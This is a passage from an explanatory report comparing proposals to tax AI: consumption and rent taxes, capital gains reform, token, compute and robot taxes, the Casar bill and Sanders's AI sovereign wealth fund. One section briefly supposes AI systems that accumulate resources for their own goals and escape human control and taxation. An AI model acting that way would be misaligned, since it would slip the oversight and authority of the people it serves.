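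They show that a government could abolish the tax on normal returns, raise the consumption tax to replace the revenue and adjust the wage tax to keep the reward for work unchanged. In the model, nobody would be worse off and savers would gain. But the proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that people's relative productivity stays the same throughout their lives. Many real households cannot save. They would gain nothing from the abolished tax and would pay more when they shop, so the reform would need to include extra payments to them to leave nobody worse off.

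Taxing rent has no such drawback, and a government can do it without taxing the normal return if it lets firms expense their investments. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on AI chips that bring in $1.08 million a year later and are then worthless, and its investors require an 8% return. Under a 21% profit tax with expensing, the firm deducts the $1 million at once and saves $210,000 of tax, so the chips cost it $790,000. A year later it pays $226,800 of tax on its receipts and keeps $853,200, which is 8% more than $790,000 and so the same return it would have earned without the tax.

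If the firm can't deduct the cost until the second year, it pays $16,800 of tax on its $80,000 profit. Its return drops to 6.3%, and it does not buy the chips. Now suppose the firm has no serious competitors, so the chips bring in $1.5 million. With expensing, the tax comes to $88,200 in second-year money, which is 21% of the $420,000 the firm earns above its normal return. The government could set a very high rate on such a tax without making the investment unattractive.

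A real rent tax is harder to design. The firm must not also deduct interest on the money it borrowed, or the tax system may subsidise the investment. The government must also refund tax on losses as readily as it taxes gains. For example, ten firms might each spend $1 billion on rival AI models, with nine failing and the tenth earning $11 billion. Investors in all ten together made only 10%, even though the winner appears to have earned an enormous rent. A 50% tax on the winner's $10 billion gain, with no refunds for the losers, would leave the investors as a group with only $6 billion of the $10 billion they put in.

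Korinek and Lockwood list several sources of rent that could grow in an AI economy: land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, datasets that nobody can reproduce and monopoly profits. Governments would still need to tax these carefully. For example, the known deposits of rare earths are fixed, but a heavy tax on them would discourage companies from looking for more.

### When AI systems absorb the output

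Korinek and Lockwood describe several ways for an economy to enter Stage 2. A few owners of AI companies might already consume as much as they want and reinvest everything else. Or AI systems might accumulate resources and build data centres and power plants for their own goals. Either way, the output would go to neither wages nor human consumption, and the government would have to tax the capital itself, including its normal return.

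They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the model, an AI system owns all the capital, uses part of the output for its own aims and invests the rest. People live on the tax. The best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%, about the rate at which economists commonly assume people discount the future.

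This 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it takes much more than a 4% income tax would. Suppose an AI system starts the year with $100 billion of capital and has $120 billion at the end, after its own spending. The government takes $4.8 billion, or 24% of the year's gain, and $115.2 billion remains invested. If the capital had grown by only 5%, the same tax would take $4.2 billion of a $5 billion gain.

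The result also depends on an assumption about how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. In the basic version, the best rate doesn't depend on how fast AI capital grows. If people are less willing, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the rate rises to about 11% with the example's 20% growth. The best rate is also higher for more impatient societies.

Corporate income tax could be a starting point for such a levy, since it already applies to legal entities that are not people. But its deductions for equipment and interest exist largely to exempt the normal return on capital, which a harvesting tax would have to cover.

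Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, comments on an earlier draft of their paper and agrees that governments will probably tax consumption more. Weinzierl thinks the change would be easier than the draft suggests. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and American tax breaks for retirement and other saving make the US income tax work rather like a consumption tax for most households. If AI brings great abundance, moderate tax rates should be enough, and there would be little to gain from taxing goods at different rates to correct small distortions. In the published paper, Korinek and Lockwood accept part of this argument and write that current tax systems may be fairly well placed for the change.

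Weinzierl sees what happens to people who lose their careers as the more urgent problem. In the model, everyone receives the same payment whether or not they work, much like a universal basic income. Weinzierl doubts this would be enough to help societies through the change and suggests large negative tax rates, in effect wage subsidies, for work that people find meaningful but the market does not reward. Korinek and Lockwood would tie payments to work only if work brings benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as social contact or political stability.

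Weinzierl also defends capital taxes for a reason that the model leaves out. Nearly all countries tax dividends, interest and corporate profits despite the economic theory against it. Weinzierl explains this by arguing that these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit can outweigh the loss of investment. The argument would be stronger if AI made a few owners extremely rich.

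On Stage 2, Weinzierl asks why an AI system outside human control would let anyone tax it. The harvesting model does not address this question, because it assumes that the government can still collect taxes. It therefore fits a world where people control AI but its owners reinvest nearly everything, and is of little use for one where people have lost control.

### The case for higher taxes on capital and profits

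Other economists and policy groups want to start taxing capital more heavily now. Price and Suresh recommend that the federal tax system rely more on corporate tax and excise taxes (taxes on particular goods). They also recommend stopping companies from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries.

Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center argue that better taxation of capital income would do more for public finances than any special tax on AI. The CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, and even the most favourable AI scenarios Gordon and Patel discuss leave it near 126%. In a scenario where the gains go mainly to capital, taxing those gains at ordinary rates would bring debt below its current share of GDP. That estimate holds income constant, so it doesn't account for any investment the higher tax rate would discourage. Their options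 include higher corporate and capital gains rates and a wealth tax, though they also mention that many economists favour a broad consumption tax.

Capital gains are a target because investors owe tax only when they sell. Suppose a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $10 billion. If the founder sells, the federal tax at the top rate of 23.8% is about $2.4 billion. If the founder keeps the shares until death, the heirs can sell them at once and owe no income tax on the $10 billion, because US law resets the purchase price to the value on the day of death. Tax lawyers call this reset "step-up in basis".

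*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), a paper for the progressive Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, describes several bills that would change this. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax very rich people every year on the rise in value of their publicly traded shares. They could still wait to pay tax on harder-to-value assets until they sold them, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. Other bills would tax long-term gains and dividends at the same rates as wages, at least for high earners. Wamhoff and colleagues don't recommend any single response to AI, but they think Congress should at least strengthen existing taxes on personal and corporate income.

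OpenAI joined the debate in April with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". Angelo's *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests higher taxes on corporate income, on capital gains "at the top" and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and wants governments to explore taxes on automated labour. OpenAI does not propose any rates. It gives the usual reason for such taxes, that AI may shift income from wages to profits and capital gains. PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base* adds that the company also wants wage-linked incentives for firms that keep and retrain their workers. Because these incentives would again depend on the labour base, a firm with few employees could claim little.

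Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, would exempt anyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. He estimates that people earning more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026), and believes the exemption would not require a higher overall tax burden.

Raising tax rates on capital gains and dividends would bring in a limited amount. Income tax on them now raises about $271 billion a year. If all of that came from people paying the top 20% rate, and Congress raised that rate to 37%, the top rate on wages, the extra revenue would be about $230 billion, roughly an eighth of what payroll taxes raise. It would be less once investors began to sell fewer shares. Taxing gains every year or at death would add more, but taxes on capital gains could replace only part of the payroll tax unless AI made those gains much larger.

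### What the two camps disagree about

Both camps would tax monopoly profits from AI. They disagree about expensing, which exempts the normal return from tax. Wamhoff and colleagues want Congress to repeal it and make firms deduct the cost of equipment gradually as it wears out. In the example of the $1 million of chips, the government would then collect $16,800 on an investment that earns only 8%. Michel would keep expensing because firms already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. Michel sees a tax on normal returns as a second tax on wages that people have saved, and argues that workers bear much of it because lower investment holds down their productivity and pay. Michel also thinks that returns above normal should face the same tax rate as wages, and that existing taxes already reach them.

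How much this matters depends on competition. If a few companies dominate AI and earn large rents, the two approaches would collect similar amounts from them at the same tax rate. If competition pushes the return on data centres down to 8%, a pure rent tax collects nothing, and a government that follows Korinek and Lockwood needs a consumption tax to fund its spending, which the United States does not have at the federal level.

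As an exception, their own model supports some tax on the normal return when a government is limited in how far it can tax consumption and wealth is unequal. A small tax on saving does little harm because people barely change their plans, and the money goes to people who need it more. The harm grows as the rate rises. So if Congress will not adopt a VAT, the theory allows for a moderate tax on capital income in Stage 1, which is closer to what Gordon and Patel want than the paper's main recommendation suggests.

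### Obstacles to a consumption tax

Congress has shown little interest in a VAT. In 2010 the Senate voted 85 to 13 for a non-binding resolution against one. Many conservatives fear that a VAT would make it too easy for the government to grow, and many on the left object that it burdens poor people most. States might not welcome a federal tax on purchases they already tax. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all federal, state and local taxes in the US. Hungary has the highest standard VAT rate in the European Union, at 27%, and also taxes income. A VAT that replaced only part of the payroll tax could have a much lower rate.

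A consumption tax on its own does take a larger share of income from poorer households, as critics say. Under a 10% tax, a family that has an income of $40,000 and spends all of it on taxable goods pays $4,000, or 10% of its income. A family with an income of $1 million that spends $400,000 on taxable goods pays $40,000, or 4%. If the government sends every family $4,000 from the proceeds, the first family pays nothing on balance and the second pays $36,000. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest replacing the flat rate with progressive rates on each household's income minus its net savings, which would require annual returns much like those for income tax.

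A cash payment does less for retired people with savings. They paid income tax and payroll tax while working, and a new VAT would tax the same money again when they spent it. This follows from the equivalence in the model, where part of the consumption tax is a one-off levy on existing wealth. The levy doesn't discourage work or saving, since the wealth already exists, but retired people could fairly object that Congress had changed the rules too late for them to adjust. Introducing the tax slowly would reduce the harm to them, although people could then buy expensive goods before it took effect.

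### Profits that move abroad or never appear

Higher taxes on capital face strong opposition too. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) notes that lower taxes on capital have been a central aim of American conservatives since Ronald Reagan's presidency, and that Congress cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. Axios expects ideas such as OpenAI's to become politically possible only if AI causes severe disruption, though it adds that Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

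Companies can also move their profits. An AI company might transfer the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary to use them. The payments reduce its taxable profit at home, even if its engineers and customers have not moved. This saves more tax when the home country's corporate rate is higher. Wamhoff and colleagues favour bills by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders that would make American companies pay US tax on foreign profits that other governments tax too lightly. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the OECD's minimum tax on large companies, with higher minimum rates for the most profitable digital corporations. A VAT is less exposed to profit shifting because it depends on where the customer is.

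Some AI companies may report no taxable profit in any country. A company that takes in $10 billion and spends $12 billion on chips can deduct the whole cost under expensing and owe no corporate tax that year. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, notes that deductions for AI investment may reduce businesses' taxable income in the short term. A rent tax is meant to work this way, since the government collects later if the investment pays off. But governments must pay pensions every month, and a company that keeps expanding can postpone its tax for many years. Gordon and Patel warn that even a tax on windfall profits may raise little for years.

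The company's shareholders may become much richer in the meantime, because share prices reflect expected profits. An annual tax on unsold gains, such as Wyden's, would collect from the richest of them before the company reported any profit. It would also tie public revenue to the stock market. If AI shares rose for three years and then crashed, shareholders would claim large losses, and the Treasury would have to refund tax or let them pay less in later years.

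## The view that governments should tax tokens, compute or robots

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are still making losses, as Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University. Some politicians, researchers and executives therefore want to tax the work AI does, or the machines and electricity it needs, so that the government collects money from the first sale.

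Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, brought the idea wide attention in February 2017. He pointed out that a factory worker who does $50,000 of work pays income tax and social security tax on it. According to the blog essay *Reforming the Fiscal Architecture for an Automated World* (2026), he said that if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at the same level". In the same week the European Parliament called for common rules on robots but rejected a robot tax to support displaced workers. Later that year South Korea's government moved to reduce a tax credit for companies that buy automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it only made a subsidy smaller.

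Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 and called for taxes on both tokens and robots. He argued that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

### What each tax would count

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so a token tax might be fairly easy to collect. A government could charge a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. Tom Steyer, an investor who ran for governor of California in 2026, favoured a fixed charge of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process. Bloomberg Government reports that Steyer did not specify the fraction and that the money would go into a state investment fund.

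A tax on each token would have to be tiny. If a company sells tokens at $10 per million, a tax of one-hundredth of a cent per token comes to $100 per million, ten times the price. A fixed tax also takes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. Fifty cents per million tokens is 5% of a $10 price but 50% of a $1 price. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* compares token taxes to the "bit tax", an early internet-era proposal to tax each unit of data sent over a network. The bit tax would have been far higher on a film than on a bank transfer, regardless of their value.

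A percentage tax avoids this problem. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it, while admitting that this was against his own economic interest. When customers pay by the token, a tax on revenue and a tax on the value of tokens are equivalent. The two differ when people use a chatbot for free, because the company processes tokens but earns no revenue from them.

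In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht explains that "compute tax" can mean a tax on owning computing equipment or on using it. An ownership tax of $1,000 a year on every AI chip would cost the owner the same whether the chip was busy or idle. With a usage tax of 10 cents an hour, the owner would owe $800 for a chip that ran for 8,000 hours and nothing for an idle one.

A government could also tax the calculations that chips perform, known as floating-point operations, or FLOPs. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that FLOPs are a poor measure of the work AI takes over. If engineers halve the calculations a model needs to write the code for a website, the tax halves too, although the customer gets the same website. Irwin, Wu and Barez prefer a tax on tokens because the code's length, and so its token count, would stay the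 same. But a token tax could also fall as models improve, because a better model may need fewer attempts, and therefore fewer tokens, to finish the same job.

In a May 2026 *Time* article, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on the electricity that data centres use, a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax (Fulton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). The article said tax reform should help pay for free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance, Common Dreams reports.

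Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill that would tax data centres with more than one megawatt of power capacity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity, which is how much Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated all American data centres used in 2023. They use more now, so the tax would probably raise more. But $1.76 billion is only about a thousandth of payroll tax revenue.

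An electricity tax makes sense if the aim is to limit strain on power grids, and it rewards companies for using efficient equipment. But electricity use is a crude measure of lost wages, because data centres also store photographs and keep banks' records. Wamhoff and colleagues add that lawmakers would have to decide how to treat data centres that generate their own power, which utility companies do not meter.

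Robots are harder to count than kilowatt-hours. Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" A car factory might have one machine with six arms or six machines with one arm each. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed excise taxes on automating technology in general. Those taxes would require an even broader definition.

Zak Kidd, founder of the technology firm AskHumans, would instead charge businesses for each task that a humanoid robot does in place of a person. Kidd's example, in Angelo's article, is a hotel that replaces a housekeeper on $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2 an hour. If either takes half an hour to clean a room, the housekeeper costs the hotel about $15.07 per room, including the employer's payroll tax, and the government collects $2.14 in payroll tax from the hotel and the housekeeper combined. If the government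 charged the robot's owner the same $2.14, the robot would still cost only $3.14 per room.

Only this design could replace the lost payroll tax in full without making the machine uncompetitive, because the charge depends on the value of the human work. However, officials would need a price list for tasks and would have to keep revising it as robots took on work that no one had been paid to do. Restricting the tax to humanoid robots would also give manufacturers a reason to build cleaning machines without arms and legs to avoid it. Kidd would not extend the tax to AI software, because it is hard to separate the software's contribution to office work from the human's.

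The proposals look modest when applied to the $30,000 AI service that replaced a worker on $100,000:

| Proposal | What the government would count | Tax on the $30,000 service |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI revenue, at 3% | $900 |
| Weinberg | Tokens, at 10% of their price | $3,000 |
| Salinas | Data-centre electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $375, if a tenth of the fee buys power at 8 cents |
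| Warren | Data-centre electricity | Depends on the rate |
| Steyer | Tokens, at a fixed amount each | Depends on the rate |

The Treasury would need a 41% tax on the AI service to recover the $12,200 it loses if the employer keeps the saving as profit, and a 95% tax to recover the full $28,500 it loses if customers or a foreign supplier get the saving. An employer who saves $77,650 by replacing a worker would not keep the worker to avoid a charge of $900 or even $3,000. Taxes this low could raise large sums only if businesses and households bought a great deal of AI, including for work that people never did.

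### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed plan before the U.S. Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill would tax certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. It excludes some research and non-profit uses.

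According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a company would work out two amounts each year and pay the larger:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed
- 3% of what customers paid for its AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies

Casar told the *New York Times* that the bill uses both measures so that companies cannot avoid the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. For ordinary sales, the 3% tax on revenue will always be larger. A company would pay the tax on tokens instead only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which could happen if it gave much of its service away. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $12 billion but earns $7 billion because many of its users pay nothing. It would pay the $240 million tax on tokens, because the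 tax on revenue would be only $210 million.

Both rates rise with unemployment. The starting rates apply as long as the unemployment measure U-4 is 5% or less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates U-4 from a monthly survey of households. Like the main unemployment rate, it includes people who are out of work and looking for a job, but it also includes "discouraged" workers, who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them.

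The bill replaces wages with tokens or revenue as the tax base, but still relies on a labour statistic to set the rate. The rate can therefore miss much of the harm AI does to workers. A translator who takes a shop job at half the pay still counts as employed, so U-4 does not rise. It also does not rise when a 60-year-old programmer gives up on work and retires. But a recession caused by a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI even if AI had displaced no one. The bill would give the Bureau $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's wider effects, such as lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work, but the tax rate would still follow U-4. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

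All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, named after the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid leave, and a person would have to perform its main duties. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training each year.

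Every $100 billion of AI sales would bring in $3 billion at the starting rate. If a fifth of that went on training and each job cost $75,000 a year in public spending, the rest would pay for 32,000 jobs. A million such jobs would cost $75 billion a year, or 15% of $500 billion of AI sales. The programme could therefore respond to mass unemployment only if AI sales or the tax rate rose very steeply, which its sponsors expect in that case. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. Her argument assumes that AI sales and unemployment rise together. If AI mostly helps people do their jobs better, sales could grow enormously without job losses, and the tax would raise a lot of money for a programme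 few people needed.

The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs such a model on its own computers buys no tokens, but it would owe the tax if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs". This closes a gap but requires the tax authority to find out why a company employs fewer people. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that this can be hard, because a law firm may hire fewer junior lawyers without laying anyone off, and layoffs may also result from a merger or falling demand. A new company that has never employed people for the work might not owe the tax, even if an older competitor did.

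### Taxing users instead of firms

Irwin, Wu and Barez make the fullest technical case for a token tax. They define it as a percentage added to what an AI provider bills for running its models. Only providers with revenue above a threshold would pay. Rates could differ between types of model, and also between languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages.

Their main argument for taxing usage is that it is easier to locate than profit. Suppose a household in Greece pays €200 a year to an American company whose model runs in an Irish data centre. The company can record its profit in a low-tax country and owe Greece no corporate tax. A 10% token tax would still raise €20 for Greece, because the bill goes to a Greek address. Irwin and colleagues see this as a way for countries without AI companies or large data centres to share in the revenue. A VAT on digital services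 has the same advantage, and many countries already charge one.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a company that buys a chatbot for its own operations would pay no token tax. This exempts the purchase that worries most supporters of taxes on AI. An employer who replaced an accountant with a $30,000 AI service would owe nothing, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay. Irwin and colleagues also describe robot taxes as a way to treat human and automated labour equally, but a tax that exempts employers cannot do that. Steyer's plan is almost the opposite, since a campaign spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that it would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use" and spare consumers.

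The exemption also leaves a small tax base. In the design studio example, a VAT collected $1,000, but this token tax would collect nothing, because the studio is exempt as a business and the household buys a design rather than tokens.

To enforce the tax, Irwin and colleagues give a central role to cloud providers, the companies that rent out the computers on which many AI models run. The provider would audit the AI company's token count in up to three stages:

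1. It compares the company's reported count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges the tax on a standard amount of use for that type of model. Norway taxes oil companies on a similar principle, using an official price instead of the price they report.
3. If the standard amount does not work either, outside auditors examine how the model generated its output.

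Suppose an AI company reports 80 billion tokens, but the cloud provider's records are unclear. The company answered 50 million requests, and similar models use an average of 2,000 tokens per request. The standard amount is then 100 billion tokens. At $10 per million, these are worth $1 million, so a 10% tax would be $100,000.

Irwin and colleagues concede that only the third stage would work at present, because researchers have yet to develop reliable methods for the first two. Companies would also resist the third stage most, since it exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to AI companies that run models on their own computers, which in effect asks those companies to audit themselves. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, though, a government can often check invoices and bank payments, as it does for a sales tax, instead of counting tokens. Token counts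 matter mainly for a fixed charge per token and for free use, where there is no bill.

### The objection to taxing a business input

Most economists who oppose these taxes object that they fall on something businesses use to make other things. Such a tax raises costs at one stage of production, and businesses pass those costs on to the next. Tax Policy Center economists Gordon and Patel warn that the cost of a token tax could spread across the economy in this way. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the tax, and so would a laboratory that uses it to look for new drugs, even if neither had replaced any workers.

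The tax can also build up along the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which uses them to provide a claims-handling service to an insurer for $200. If both companies count as sellers of AI, a 3% revenue tax takes $3 from the first sale and $6 from the second, so the total is 4.5% of what the insurer pays. If the insurer bought the tokens and wrote the software itself, the tax would be only $3. The tax therefore favours large companies that can do more of the work in-house. A VAT avoids this because each business reclaims the tax on its purchases.

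The theory behind the objection comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, governments should tax what people consume and leave businesses free to choose the cheapest way of producing it. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing equipment for this reason, and compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Steel went into railways, bridges and machines, so a tax on it would have slowed growth in every industry that used them.

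Supporters reply that employers already pay tax on one input, labour. A worker on $40,000 costs the employer $43,060. About $8,700 of that goes in federal tax, and the worker keeps $34,360. Suppose an AI service can do the job for $40,000, all of which goes on chips, electricity and engineers. The employer saves $3,060 by switching, but the economy uses $40,000 of resources to replace someone who was willing to work for $34,360. A 10% token tax would raise the AI service's price to $44,000, so the employer would keep the worker.

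In that case the tax prevents a wasteful replacement. If the service cost $30,000, replacing the worker would save resources, and the 10% tax would not prevent it. But the tax also falls on the hospital and the drug laboratory, where there is no taxed worker to protect. Cutting payroll tax would remove the bias without this side effect, though the government would need to raise the money elsewhere. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, combines the two approaches by calling for taxes on labour to be replaced with a tax on AI.

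The damage from a token tax depends mainly on its rate. Suppose businesses spend $100 billion on AI and reduce their use by 1% for every 1% of tax. A 3% tax raises $2.9 billion, and the uses that businesses give up would have been worth about $45 million more than they cost. A 30% tax raises $21 billion, but the loss grows to about $4.5 billion. The objection is therefore weak against Amodei's 3% and much stronger against a rate high enough to replace the tax on wages. The loss would be greater if AI use leads to further inventions, as Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues. Irwin and colleagues would phase the tax in only once AI companies' profits were very large, so that early uses could spread untaxed.

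The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, distinguishes supporters who mainly want revenue from those who want AI use to fall. The second group regards a compute tax much as health campaigners regard a cigarette tax, as a way to reduce use. They want to give workers time to adjust. Gordon and Patel point out that a single tax cannot serve both aims well, because if it sharply reduces AI use, there is little left to tax.

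Asked why a token tax was better than a higher corporate tax, Casar said that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. This supports taxing AI sales to fund a jobs programme, but it does not resolve the objection to taxing inputs. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, offered another reason for a new tax, telling Bloomberg Government that corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies.

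### What governments had done by December 2026

In May 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that no one had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress, but by the end of September there were several. Ramzanali's list of October 2026 contains 34 taxes, some already in force and others only ideas: ten on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, and five general tax reforms. No national government appears to have enacted a tax specifically on tokens, AI computing or robots, though some existing taxes apply to parts of the AI industry.

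| Status | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | VAT on AI subscriptions, in many countries | Consumer spending |
| Enacted | Digital services taxes, in several European countries | Revenue of large digital companies |
| Enacted | Minnesota's yearly fee on very large data centres | Peak electricity demand |
| Introduced in Congress | AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Token value or AI revenue |
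| Introduced in Congress | Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | Electricity |
| Introduced in Congress | Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies |
| Under official study | Tax on data-centre operators (Wyden) | Gross receipts |
| Suggested | Plans by Amodei, Gates, Kidd, Steyer, Warren and Weinberg | Tokens, revenue, electricity, robots or tasks |

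European digital services taxes apply mainly to online advertising and marketplaces, so they have covered little AI revenue so far. The United States has threatened tariffs in response to these taxes, and a country that taxed American AI companies might face similar threats.

In May, Senator Mark Kelly wanted AI companies to make a "contribution" to a fund for workers but would not say whether it would be a tax. In September, he introduced a bill that would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*. Wyden's tax is still an outline, which Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee published in August with a request for comments, particularly on how to spend the money. Sanders has also introduced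 a bill, under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares.

Proposals in Europe are vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that AI should be taxed across Europe, but he was unsure how. According to *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026), a think tank in Britain suggested a token tax in August 2026 as one response to an ageing population and a changing economy. The suggestion is not government policy.

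Some American groups want to prevent such taxes. In July 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, adopted one that would stop states from taxing AI less favourably than other activities. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance wrote the text and published it in *Taxing Bias* (2025).

The bills in Congress will lapse if they don't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027. H.R. 10044 has not had a vote. Democrats won back both chambers in the November elections, so Casar, Kelly and Salinas could reintroduce their bills under more favourable leadership, though President Trump could still veto them.

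## The view that the public should own shares in AI companies

Some politicians, academics and AI executives would rather give the public shares in AI companies than tax tokens, electricity or robots. Such a tax raises money only if lawmakers choose the right thing to count. A share gains value as the company's expected profits grow, whether they come from subscriptions, advertising, new drugs or something nobody sells yet.

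Shares in AI companies would work like insurance for a government that depends on taxing wages. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the valuations of AI companies rest on an expected transfer of wealth from labour to capital. If investors are right, a government with shares in those companies gains as its payroll tax revenue shrinks. If they are wrong, the shares return less than expected, but people keep their jobs and go on paying tax. Korinek and Lockwood also see merit in early public stakes, although they prefer consumption taxes.

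### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders published the most far-reaching plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would create a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and give it half the shares of every large AI company. Sanders's main justification is that companies trained their models on books, art, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, so the bill treats AI as a public resource.

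The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, chipmakers, owners of large data centres and makers of advanced robots. It would not phase in gradually, so a company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. A company that also has other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, with no common directors, loans or shareholdings.

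Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Its existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company had several classes of share with different voting rights, the Treasury would get the same mix.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also taxes every later issue of shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion after paying the tax wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. It must give the fund one free share for each share it sells. The new money raises the company's value to $110 billion, so the fund's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they put in, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Most owners would try to borrow the money instead,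 because the bill does not tax debt. The rule also covers shares that companies give to employees, a common form of pay in the industry.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many company directors as those votes allowed. Half the votes are enough to block a decision but not to force one through. The directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, and the bill protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Sanders told reporters that the directors could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Blocking such decisions would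 protect payroll tax revenue but could also reduce the fund's income.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the initial payment at more than $1,000 per person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, about a fifth of what payroll taxes raise.

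The fund would have difficulty raising that much cash. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is far more than the $404 billion the CBO expects corporate tax to raise from all American companies in 2026, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value instead of 5%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

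### A valuable company with no profit

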